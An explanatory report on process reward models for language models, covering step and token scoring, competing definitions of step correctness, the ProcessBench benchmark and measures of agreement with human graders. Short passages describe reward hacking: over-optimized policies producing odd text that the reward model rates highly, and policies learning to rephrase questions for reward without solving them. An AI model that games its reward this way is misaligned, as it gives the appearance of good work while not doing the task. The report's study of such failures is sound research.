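# Process reward models for language generation: how step and token scores are trained, used and compared with human judgement

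## From judging whole answers to judging steps

A process reward model (PRM) scores parts of a language model's text, such as a line of reasoning, a sentence or, at the finest, a single word. An ordinary reward model gives the finished text one score. Developers use either kind of score to pick the best of several answers or to train the language model further. The idea began in grade-school mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first thorough comparison between feedback on each step of a solution and feedback on its final answer. PRMs have since spread to competition mathematics, code, prose and tool use, where a language model calls other software such as a search engine.

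One solution from those experiments makes the difference concrete. Julia's boat leaks, and takes on two litres of water for every ten feet she rows towards the shore. She rows twenty feet in sixteen seconds, and the shore is 64 seconds away. How much water has the boat taken on when she lands? She covers 80 feet, so the answer is 16 litres. The model's solution, slightly shortened, ran like this:

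| Line | What the model wrote | Everything right so far? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Julia rowed 20 feet in 16 seconds. | yes |
| 2 | So she rows at 20/16 = 1.25 feet per second. | yes |
| 3 | The shore is 64 seconds away. | yes |
| 4 | So the distance is 64 × 1.25 = 80 feet. | yes |
| 5 | The boat took in 2 litres for every 10 feet. | yes |
| 6 | So for every 10 feet it took in 2/10 = 0.2 litres. | no |
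| 7 | The boat took in 0.2 litres per second. | no |
| 8 | So for 80 feet it would take in 80 × 0.2 = 1.6 litres. | no |
| 9 | The boat had taken in 1.6 litres at the shore. | no |
| 10 | Final answer: 16 | no |

Anyone who checks only the last line would give this solution full marks. But in line 6 the boat takes on a fifth of a litre per ten feet, when it should be per foot. Line 7 turns the same figure into a rate per second, and line 9 gives 1.6 litres, a tenth of the answer on the next line. The person who graded the solution marked line 6 as the first mistake. The third column follows the convention of Uesato and colleagues, which counts every line after the first mistake as wrong, including the final answer. The line scores show the reader that the first five lines are sound and that the solution first goes wrong at line 6.

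Training rewarded this model only for correct final answers, and we don't know how it arrived at 16. Uesato and colleagues warn that written steps don't necessarily reflect the computation inside the network, so a PRM grades only the steps as written.

### How often a right answer hides a wrong step

How often a solution with a right final answer contains a wrong step depends on how hard the problem is. In *PROCESSBENCH*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked experts with doctoral-level mathematics to read solutions by twelve openly available models, and counted how many of the solutions with a right final answer contained a wrong step. The problems came from four public test sets that most research into step scores relies on.

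| Test set | Problems | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8,500 school word problems, each taking 2 to 8 steps of arithmetic | 3.5% |
| MATH | 12,500 high-school competition problems, in five levels of difficulty | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 8,476 problems in mathematics and physics, from olympiads and the Chinese college entrance exam | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 4,428 competition problems, many from olympiads, rated for difficulty on a ten-point scale | 51.8% |

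In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, which they designed so that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem. MATH is much harder. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) gave six university students an hour to solve twenty of its problems without a calculator. A student who does not like mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18. Language models at the time solved between 3% and 7% of the test problems.

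OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH followed in 2024, as the older sets grew too easy. The best model tested in *OlympiadBench* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2024) scored 17.97% on its problems. When *Omni-MATH* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) appeared, a model from OpenAI already solved 94.8% of MATH, but the best score on the new set was 60.5%. All of these scores are dated, and 51.8% should not be taken as a figure for the models of 2026. The pattern may hold up better than the numbers. Zheng and colleagues found that, for every model they examined, right answers contained wrong steps more often as the problems got harder, and that no single model was much worse than the rest.

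### Tokens, chains of reasoning and steps

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then samples one token and adds it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities. The reference solutions in OlympiadBench average 347 tokens, so a single score for a solution of that length covers about 347 separate choices.

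A chain of reasoning (or chain of thought) is the working that a model writes before its answer. Writing it can help the model as well as the reader. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model to give only the final answer to GSM8K problems, its success rate fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. But on the harder MATH problems, Hendrycks and colleagues found that their models did worse when they wrote out a solution first, presumably because so much of the working was wrong.

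Scoring a chain of reasoning step by step requires deciding where each step ends, usually at a line break. Uesato and colleagues treated each line as a step, and Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained their model to write one step per line only to make its solutions easier to split. Line breaks are a crude way to divide reasoning. Line 3 of the boat solution only repeats a fact from the problem, yet it counts as a step and gets a score. In another solution from the 2022 experiments, a grader marked an empty line as the first mistake, although the researchers thought the solution was fine.

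Models also differ in how often they start a new line. Zheng and colleagues found some solutions split into fragments too short to mean anything alone and others written in long paragraphs with several inferences in each. They removed all the line breaks and had one language model insert new ones into every solution. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) list other remedies. Some researchers merge neighbouring lines, and others divide solutions according to how confident the model was as it wrote.

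Prose has no lines of working, so its natural unit is a sentence or a paragraph. At the finest level, a scorer can treat every token as a step, which removes the need to decide where to divide the text. This can locate an error very precisely (in line 6 of the boat solution, the error is in the words "10 feet", which should be "foot"), but a single token is often too little text to be right or wrong.

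### Reward models for answers and for steps

The commonest kind of reward model grew out of people's preferences. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and say which they like better. A developer then takes a language model, replaces its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjusts it until the preferred response tends to get the higher number. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y^{+}$ for the response the annotator chose, $y^{-}$ for the one they rejected and $R$ for the reward model's score. The loss, which training makes as small as possible, is

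$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(R(x, y^{+}) - R(x, y^{-})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that a person would prefer $y^{+}$. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If the preferred response leads by 2 points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13; if it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the formula from the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons, and points out that only differences between scores matter. Adding 100 to every score leaves the loss unchanged. A score of 3 from such a model therefore means little without the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

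In mathematics nobody needs to ask for preferences, since a program can compare the final answer with the known one. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from such verdicts. It takes the problem and a complete solution and returns one score, usually an estimate of the probability that the answer is right. A PRM returns a score for each step, given the problem and the steps before it. For a solution with steps $y_1, \dots, y_n$ the contrast is

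$$\text{ORM: } r = R(x, y_1, \dots, y_n) \qquad\qquad \text{PRM: } r_i = R(x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, y_i).$$

The terms get confused in practice because many ORMs output a score at every token. Cobbe and colleagues built theirs this way. It learned more slowly at first than a version with a single output at the end, but later overtook it. It is still an ORM because training gives every token in a solution the same label, based on whether the final answer was judged correct. Users normally take the score at the last token as the score for the whole solution.

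In an ORM's training data, all ten lines of the boat solution carry the label "correct", whereas in a PRM's data the label changes at line 6. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that their own ORM has this fault, because automatic checking misgrades any solution that reaches the right answer by wrong reasoning. PRMs cost more to train because someone or something has to judge the individual steps. Lightman and colleagues paid people to label 800,000 steps, a collection known as PRM800K. Others compute labels automatically, and the meaning of the resulting number depends on the method.

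### Writing as a series of choices

The rest of this report uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The action is the next token or step, depending on how finely the text is divided. The policy is the language model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible action in each state, written $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$. The reward is a number given after an action.

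The reinforcement learning scheme is simpler than usual for text, because when a language model adds a line, the next state is the old text with that line at the end. By contrast, a thermostat (Lambert's example) can switch on the heater, but how fast the room warms depends on physics.

Rewards can be given for a whole response or for parts of it. In standard training on human preferences, as Lambert describes it, the complete response counts as one action with one reward. An ORM fits this setup. It would reward the boat solution for ending in 16, without distinguishing line 4, which is useful, from line 7, which is false. Working out which parts deserve credit or blame is the problem of credit assignment. A PRM is one attempt to solve it, treating each step as an action with its own reward.

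Training then runs in a loop. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. This method doesn't require reference answers to copy, but it does depend on a good score, and a reward model's score only approximates what people want. A policy optimized too heavily for that score can start to produce odd text that the reward model rates highly.

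The standard safeguard is a penalty for drifting away from the model that training started from, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The left-hand term is the average reward of the responses that the policy generates. The average on the right is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much more probable the policy's responses are under the policy than under the reference model. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. The developer sets $\beta$, and a larger value keeps the policy closer to its starting point but leaves it less room to increase the reward.

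### Picking one answer from many

Scores are also useful without further training. In best-of-N, the policy writes N responses to the same prompt and the user keeps the one with the highest score. Cobbe and colleagues did this with 100 solutions per problem. More samples helped up to about 400, after which results got worse because the larger pools included wrong solutions that the scorer rated highly. Using a PRM this way requires combining its step scores into one number per response. Lightman and colleagues multiply the probabilities that each step is correct, so a solution with ten steps at 0.95 each scores about 0.60.

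How well best-of-N works depends on how well the scorer picks answers. Gao and colleagues found that a strong open model answered 36.2% of Omni-MATH problems correctly with one attempt per problem, and 35.95% when a reward model chose among 256 attempts.

Majority voting uses no reward model. The policy writes N solutions, and the most common final answer wins. This is hard to beat, and it is the usual baseline that a reward model must outperform to justify the extra computation. The two can also be combined by weighting each solution's vote by its score. Suppose three solutions end in 12, with scores of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and two end in 10, with scores of 0.9 and 0.4. A plain majority picks 12. Best-of-N picks 10, and so does the weighted vote, by 1.3 to 0.8. Any kind of voting needs final answers that match exactly, as Uesato and colleagues note. Whole numbers can match, but two essays on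 the same question practically never will, so essays have to be selected by score alone.

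## What a step's score can mean

If a PRM gives a line of reasoning a score of 0.6, the score could be the probability that the line is right, the chance that the policy will reach the right final answer if it continues from there, or a rating of how well the line reads. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) found in their survey, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, that papers on PRMs don't make clear whether a score measures a step's soundness or its usefulness. Researchers commonly train a scorer on one and test it on the other.

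### Four targets

Step correctness is a verdict on the step itself, given the problem and the earlier steps. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, call a step erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from the context. With $x$ for the problem and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the steps, the correctness of step $i$ is then

$$c_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y_i \text{ is true and follows from } x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

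A step is either right or wrong on this definition, so a score of 0.6 only measures the scorer's doubt.

A step can be wrong in more than one way. Lee and Hockenmaier separate groundedness (agreement with the information given) from validity (sound inference). If a problem gives the year of Einstein's death as 1955 and a step gives it as 1965, the step is ungrounded. If the problem gives only his birth year, 1879, and his age at death, 76, the solver has to work out the year of death, and 1965 is an invalid inference.

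Success probability concerns what happens next. Let $\mu$ be the policy that finishes the answer and $z$ the text it adds. Then

$$V^{\mu}_i = \Pr_{z \sim \mu(\cdot \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_i)}\big[\text{the final answer of } (y_1, \dots, y_i, z) \text{ is right}\big].$$

Even a perfect scorer could output 0.6 here, because 60% of the completions end in the right answer. The score means little without knowing which model $\mu$ writes the completions, since a stronger model might succeed from the same line 95% of the time.

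Progress is the change in success probability that a step causes:

$$A^{\mu}_i = V^{\mu}_i - V^{\mu}_{i-1}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} A^{\mu}_i = V^{\mu}_n - V^{\mu}_0.$$

$V^{\mu}_0$ is the chance of a correct answer before the first step, and $V^{\mu}_n$ is 1 if the completed answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If $V^{\mu}_0$ is 0.5 and the answer is correct, the progress of the steps adds up to 0.5, however many steps there are.

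There is no agreed formula for the quality a reader sees in a passage. A usable definition has to name the readers and the question they answer, for example the average rating that a group of editors gives a paragraph for clarity. The closest concept in research on reasoning is Lee and Hockenmaier's coherence. If a solution continues "Next, we add 42 to 16" and nothing has explained the 42, a reader is lost, even if the 42 is correct and a patient reader could derive it. They consider coherence more subjective than their other criteria. Two groups of researchers who annotated the same science explanations disagreed about whether an explanation needed to state that a part of something is present in that thing. Readers can also judge a passage by what comes later, since an opening paragraph may seem pointless until the last page justifies it, but a PRM scores the paragraph given only what came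 before.

### One example, three rankings

Suppose a policy has a 50% chance of solving a problem. It writes a correct step, restates something it has already established, makes a mistake and then corrects it.

| Step | Success probability before | Success probability after | Correctness | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | +0.1 |
| Restatement | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
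| Slip | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Repair | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 | +0.3 |

The slip ranks last on correctness, and the other three steps tie. The repair has the highest success probability, 0.7, followed by the correct step and the restatement at 0.6 and the slip at 0.4. The correct step ranks above the restatement on progress because it raised the success probability by 0.1, while the restatement left it unchanged.

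The restatement's 0.6 comes entirely from the step before it. If a trainer adds up success probabilities, each further restatement adds another 0.6 to the total, so the model is rewarded for padding. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) report in *Rewarding Progress* that policies trained on a strong model's success probabilities learned to rephrase the question and never solved it.

The repair gains 0.3, but 0.2 of that only recovers what the slip lost. Together the two steps gain 0.1, the same as the correct step alone. A trainer who rewarded gains and ignored losses would give a slip and its repair a reward of 0.3, three times the reward for getting the step right.

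How to combine the scores also depends on what they mean. The product of the probabilities that each step is correct is a rough probability that the whole solution is sound. Multiplying the four success probabilities, however, gives about 0.10 for a solution whose current chance of success is 0.7, and every extra step with a chance below 1 lowers the product. In *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Feng, Kong and colleagues (2024) tested the product with both kinds of score. It did nearly as well as the best method with correctness scores, but consistently badly with success probabilities, where it favoured short solutions.

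### Hard cases

Other steps are harder to place. Consider the equation $3x + 6 = 21$, whose solution is $x = 5$.

Rewriting the equation as $6 + 3x = 21$ is valid but useless. The step's correctness is 1, its progress is about zero, and its success probability is unchanged. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) scores validity and redundancy separately, so it can mark such a step as valid but redundant. But a step that is useless to a person may still help a model. Setlur and colleagues argue that a policy sometimes needs trivial or repetitive steps to find the answer. Under a policy that needed this one, the rewritten equation would make real progress.

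Now suppose the solution moves the 6 across with the wrong sign and gets $3x = 27$, but the policy checks its work and usually catches the mistake. Its success probability might fall only from 0.95 to 0.90. The step is wrong, yet it scores higher than any step in the table. One remedy is a prompt in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) that tells a model judge to mark a step as incorrect if later reasoning had to fix a flaw in it, even when the final answer is right.

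That remedy works only when the correction is visible, and the boat solution jumps from 1.6 litres to a final answer of 16 without showing one. The success probability after the last line is 1 because it depends only on the final answer. If the policy would usually have answered 1.6 at that point, the last line makes the most progress even though it has the least support.

A correct step can also score low. A solver may set up the right integral, but if a small model cannot evaluate it, the step's success probability under that model is close to zero. Its progress may even be negative if the small model was more likely to guess the answer before the step by trying a few whole numbers. Under a stronger model, the same step might score 0.9.

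Researchers disagree most about valid algebra that follows an earlier error. If a solution reaches $3x = 27$ by mistake and concludes that $x = 9$, the division is right but the result is wrong. Under the convention of Uesato and colleagues, the division counts as wrong. Jia and colleagues reach a similar result by labelling all the text so far instead of the single step, so the text stays incorrect after its first error, whatever follows. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) is more forgiving. It marks a step incorrect if it builds on the error, but correct if it fixes the error or starts a sound new approach. Feng and colleagues point out that Lightman and colleagues' labels can also mark a step correct after an error, because a step need not depend on everything before it. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, avoid the problem by labelling only the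 position of the first error, on the grounds that correctness may be ambiguous after that.

In the worked example, if every step after an error counts as wrong, the repair drops from a tie for first place to a tie for last, even though it raised the chance of success more than any other step.

A newer proposal keeps track of whether an error is still standing. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, treat the reasoning at each point as either valid or burdened with an unresolved error. For each step, their model estimates a break probability $\alpha_i$, that the step spoils valid reasoning, and a repair probability $\beta_i$, that it puts invalid reasoning right. The probability $g_i$ that the reasoning is valid after step $i$ is

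$$g_i = g_{i-1}(1 - \alpha_i) + (1 - g_{i-1})\beta_i, \qquad g_0 = 1.$$

Suppose $g$ is 0.95 before the step $3x = 27$, which has a break probability of 0.9 and a repair probability of 0.05. The step lowers $g$ to 0.10. The division that gives $x = 9$ has break and repair probabilities of 0.02 each, so $g$ hardly changes, rising to 0.11. If the policy then corrects the sign error, in a step with a break probability of 0.02 and a repair probability of 0.8, $g$ rises to 0.82. These probabilities are invented to illustrate their formula. A single correct-or-incorrect label for the division could not record both that something is still wrong, as the low $g$ shows, and that the division did not cause it, as the low break probability shows.

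### Two axioms and a repaired mistake

Feng and colleagues noticed that the literature had no formal definition of step correctness, and proposed one in an appendix. Each step, given the steps before it, is either correct or incorrect, subject to two axioms:

- If every step of a solution is correct, its final answer is right.
- If any step of a solution is incorrect, its final answer is wrong.

From these they conclude that a step is correct if at least one solution with a right final answer contains it, along with the steps before it. Half of this is immediate. If a right solution contains the step, the step cannot be incorrect, or the answer would have been wrong. The other half is that a step with no right continuation is incorrect. The axioms do not quite force this, since one could blame a later step instead, but it is the natural reading. For any text that the policy $p$ can produce,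 the result amounts to

$$c_i = 1 \quad \text{exactly when} \quad V^{p}_i > 0.$$

Correctness in this sense is success probability rounded up to 1 whenever it is above zero.

By the axioms, no step in a solution that ends in the right answer is incorrect, even a mistake that the policy later repairs. In the worked example, the slip has a success probability of 0.4, so it counts as correct, as do all ten lines of the boat solution. Experts found a wrong step in about half of the Omni-MATH solutions that reached the right answer, but under the axioms that share would be zero.

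Suppose a step counts as correct whenever the policy could still reach the right answer from it. If the policy gives every possible token some probability, however small, it could always correct an earlier mistake and start again, so every step before the final answer would count as correct, no matter how absurd.

The axioms don't describe what a careful grader marks, but they guarantee that the product of the step labels is 1 when the final answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. Feng and colleagues need this property for their proofs about how well step scores identify right answers. The axioms also fit a policy that never corrects itself and never reaches a right answer by bad reasoning. Jia and colleagues, who build on a similar principle, explicitly leave self-correction out of their main analysis.

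A common way of labelling steps comes close to the same rule. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had a policy finish each partial solution eight times. In one version of their data, they labelled the step correct if any of the eight answers was right. The slip in the worked example has a success probability of 0.4, so it would pass this test 98% of the time.

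### Should a PRM predict the future?

Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team concluded from such experiments that the field had confused PRMs with value models. In their view, a PRM should judge whether the current step is correct, while a value model predicts whether the policy will eventually succeed. Labels from completions reflect the policy's chance of success, so a scorer trained on them becomes a value model. It will give high scores to wrong steps that the policy can recover from and low scores to correct steps from which the policy cannot finish the solution.

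Their results fit the argument. They trained scorers on 264,000 samples with human labels for correctness and on 860,000 samples with labels from completions, then tested how well each found the first error in a solution. They measured this with first-error F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and on sound ones. Scorers trained on human labels averaged 56.5, and those trained on completion labels averaged 40.1 despite having more data. When the scorers were used to pick the best of eight answers, completion labels did slightly better, with an average accuracy over seven test sets of 65.9%, compared with 64.9% for human labels. Majority voting beat both with 66.2%, so this result is weak evidence for either kind of label.

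Some researchers don't accept the Qwen team's terminology. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines a step's quality as the probability of success after it, and notes that a PRM guiding generation has to judge a partial answer before the rest is available. Lambert names models by how they are trained, and would call a model trained with a label for each step a PRM even if the labels came from completions. In *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) define a PRM as any function that divides a text into steps and gives each a reward, which makes an ORM a PRM with a single step.

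The disagreement about what to reward matters more than the name. Setlur and colleagues hold that step scores exist to help the policy reach right answers, and doubt that correctness serves this purpose best, because a policy may have to write repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to a solution. They also object to using success probability alone, since it mixes the merit of a step with the merit of everything before it. Suppose a search program can keep only one of two partial solutions. The latest step took one of them from 0.60 down to 0.55, and the other from 0.30 up to 0.50. By success probability the program keeps the solution whose last step did harm. They therefore add the two measures, scoring a step by

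$$V^{\pi}_i + \lambda A^{\mu}_i,$$

where $\pi$ is the policy that they want to improve, $\mu$ is a different policy and $\lambda$ sets the weight of progress.

They use a different policy, $\mu$, because measuring progress under $\pi$ itself would add nothing to training, as standard reinforcement learning already works out the same differences from the final results. If $\mu$ is very weak or very strong, nearly every step makes zero progress, because $\mu$ fails or succeeds from almost everywhere. One way to get a policy of intermediate strength is to give $\pi$ several attempts and keep a right answer if there is one. With $K$ attempts, the success probability rises from $V^{\pi}$ to $1 - (1 - V^{\pi})^K$. Take two possible next steps, from which $\pi$ succeeds 10% and 30% of the time. With four attempts the chances are 34% and 76%, so the gap widens from 20 points to 42. With 32 attempts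 they are 97% and almost 100%, and the gap shrinks to about 3.

The two positions are compatible if they concern different uses of the score. Someone who wants to find where a proof fails needs a score for correctness, since a wrong step can still have a high chance of recovery. Success probability and progress are more direct measures for steering a policy towards more right answers, although a lucky guess can score higher on them than sound work.

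Some tasks limit what a step's score can mean. When a model uses a web browser, clicking on a link is neither true nor false, but it can bring the goal closer. *AgentPRM* (2025) therefore defines the process reward for such tasks by the chance of success, which it calls promise, and by progress. Parts of an essay can still be scored for correctness, since it may contain false statements or bad inferences, but an essay usually has no right final answer. Success probability and progress are then undefined until someone decides what counts as a successful essay, which depends on readers' judgement.

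## How people judge steps, and how a model is compared with them

Researchers test whether a PRM's scores match human judgement by having people mark where a set of solutions go wrong and checking whether the PRM marks the same places. Several later tests use the design of ProcessBench, the collection by Zheng and colleagues that was the source of the earlier figures on right answers with wrong steps. Here, a solution is flawed if the experts found a wrong step in it, regardless of its final answer, and sound if they found none.

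### Building ProcessBench

The twelve open models that generated the solutions are all from the Qwen and Llama families. The language model that re-divided the solutions into steps also changed the wording in under 0.5% of cases, so Zheng and colleagues dropped any solution whose final answer had changed. The resulting collection has 3,400 solutions, half of them with correct final answers.

The experts who marked the solutions had passed an entrance test. For each solution, they identified the first wrong step or said there was none. A step could be wrong because of a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misunderstood concept or a missing justification, and the experts could also rely on their own expertise. Whenever they were unsure how to solve a problem, they hesitated, and their marking became slower and worse. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave them the reference solutions but told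 them to keep checking every step.

Three experts read each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth read it, and then if necessary a fifth. A solution got in once three experts had given the same verdict, which for a flawed solution means naming the same step. If five verdicts split two, two and one, the solution was out. About 30% of solutions failed to get in. Among those that did, the first three experts had agreed this often:

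| Test set | Flawed solutions | Sound solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Part of the gap between the columns comes from the task itself. Judging a sound solution correctly only requires saying that it has no errors, but judging a flawed nine-step solution correctly requires picking which of the nine steps contains the first error.

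These percentages exclude the rejected solutions. The first three experts, doctoral-level mathematicians who could see the reference solutions, agreed on about 66% of the 3,400 accepted solutions. They almost never agreed on the rejected ones, so they agreed on closer to 46% of everything they read.

A high score on ProcessBench therefore means that a model matches experts where enough of them agree. It is weak evidence of how well the model judges disputed steps, which a PRM in use also has to score. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the rejected solutions may include especially hard problems. An advantage of the selection is that a model loses few points for failing to match a nearly arbitrary label.

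*GRACE* (2026), which tests whether reasoning steps stay faithful to a source text, instead builds its test set from solutions on which several model judges disagreed. Two people then labelled every step, and another annotator settled their disputes. Selecting solutions this way keeps hard cases in if the cases that divide models also divide people. They seem to, at least in ordinary text annotation, where *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports much more disagreement among models on texts that split human annotators.

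### First-error F1

Let $a_f$ be the share of flawed solutions in which the scorer names the same first wrong step as the experts, and $a_s$ the share of sound solutions in which it finds no error. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_f\,a_s}{a_f + a_s}.$$

A PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K found the first error in 29.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions and passed 86.3% of the sound ones. Its first-error F1, the harmonic mean of these two rates, is 2 × 29.8 × 86.3 / (29.8 + 86.3) = 44.3, well below their plain average of 58. The harmonic mean is used because it stays close to the lower rate. A scorer that passed every solution would average 50% without finding any errors, but its F1 would be zero.

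First-error F1 differs from the usual statistical F1, as Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hard2Verify*. The usual F1 combines the share of errors found with precision, the share of reported errors that are real. Precision depends on the mix of flawed and sound solutions, but first-error F1 doesn't. For example, 759 of the 1,000 solutions in the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench are flawed, and the same scorer would have lower precision if most were sound.

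A model's score depends partly on the tester's choices. Many PRMs output a number for each step, so the tester has to set the threshold below which a step counts as wrong. Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on GSM8K and used it for all four test sets. For *LSR-Ben*, a test with problems from science and logic, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set aside 40 solutions in each subject to choose a threshold. With a model judge (a language model that assesses the text), the wording of the question matters. Pandit and colleagues first asked judges for the first wrong step, then asked for a verdict on every step and worked out the first error from those verdicts. The change raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 52.5 to 62.8 and lowered that of Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, from 45.2 to 33.6.

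The measure also gives no credit for near misses. A scorer that flags line 7 of the boat solution, one line late, does no better than one that flags nothing. When Pandit and colleagues asked only whether a response contained any wrong step, GPT-5 scored 89.5 on the same formula, compared with 69.7 when it had to find the first one.

### Why the marking stops at the first error

Experts can defend marking valid algebra that builds on an earlier mistake as either right or wrong, so Zheng and colleagues didn't ask annotators to judge such steps. ProcessBench therefore cannot test whether a scorer recognises a repair or a second, unrelated mistake. Many of the errors in the two olympiad sets occur within the first six steps, so a good deal of the later text is unlabelled.

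Researchers who label every step need a rule for the steps that follow an error. Pandit and colleagues count any step derived from a mistake as wrong, as in a competition where only a fully correct proof earns full marks. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) labels the actions of tool-using models as helpful, neutral or harmful. It counts every action that depends on a mistake as harmful until the model corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated.

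*AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, has a finer rule for steps that follow a mistake. Such a step can still be correct if it only restates the current position, but if it uses the mistake to get further, it is wrong and gets the same error type as the original mistake. For example, if a model reports a dog that isn't in the recording and later bases its answer on the dog, the later step counts as an error about what is in the recording, not as a reasoning error. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), which covers logic puzzles, splits each step into a premise and a conclusion, and has a separate category for a flawed premise that happens to lead to a correct conclusion.

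These rules make annotators more consistent, but they don't settle which label is right. In the solution that wrongly reached $3x = 27$, a later line that only repeats the equation is wrong under the *Hard2Verify* rule but can be correct under the *AudioProcessBench* rule. A scorer could do better on one test than on the other just because its training labels followed a rule similar to that test's.

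When every step has a label, the ordinary F1 can be used. For the medical test *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) compute F1 once for detecting wrong steps and once for detecting correct steps, then average the two. Models with similar averages behaved very differently, some missing errors and others marking correct steps as wrong, so the study also reports the rates of both mistakes.

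### Other measures of fit

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two judges give the same label. It can be high by chance when one label is much more common than the rest. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had physicists rate the coherence of solutions to physics problems, but dropped the question after 92% of the ratings were the same value. Two people assigning ratings at random in those proportions would agree about 85% of the time.

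Chance-corrected agreement allows for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, Cohen's kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *DDX-TRACE* (2026), physicians judging the importance of steps in a diagnosis agreed 75.2% of the time, but κ was only 0.36, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 61% agreement.

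Several measures related to κ differ in how they estimate chance agreement. Krippendorff's α uses the labels people actually gave, while Randolph's κ treats all labels as equally likely. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, object to using any of them to compare models with people, because the measures assume interchangeable judges who make random errors. A model tends to make the same mistake every time, so its consistency is not evidence that it is right. In their tests, Claude Sonnet 3 agreed with itself almost perfectly across repeated runs of one task (α of 0.96), but its agreement with the human majority was 0.72.

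Rank correlation suits ratings on a scale. Kendall's τ takes every pair of items, counts the pairs that two judges put in the same order, subtracts those they put in opposite orders and divides by the total number of pairs. It ignores how high or low the scores are. If people rate four steps 5, 4, 3 and 1, and a PRM scores them 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, τ is a perfect 1, although the PRM gave a high score to a step that people thought terrible. Ties are also a problem. On a five-point scale, at least 20 of any 100 items must share a rating, and with right-or-wrong labels nearly everything is tied. Elangovan and colleagues note that statisticians still dispute how well rank correlations handle ties.

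Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs that two judges order the same way. Without ties it carries the same information as τ, since $\tau = 2p - 1$ when the share is $p$. The physicians in *DDX-TRACE* agreed on 74.1% of pairs about which diagnostic step should come first, where random ordering would give 50%. Pairwise agreement suits a scorer that has to choose between candidates, but it doesn't measure whether the scorer recognizes that both are bad. It also weights misordering two nearly equal steps as heavily as preferring nonsense to a sound argument.

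None of these measures tests whether a score of 0.8 means 80%. That is calibration. Two common measures of it, which *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) applies to PRMs, are the Brier score and the expected calibration error (ECE). For $N$ steps with scores $p_i$ and labels $c_i$ of 1 or 0,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - c_i)^2, \qquad \text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar{p}_b - \bar{c}_b\big|.$$

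To compute ECE, the tester sorts the steps by score into $B$ bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. Bin $b$ holds $n_b$ steps, their average score is $\bar{p}_b$, and the share of them that are correct is $\bar{c}_b$.

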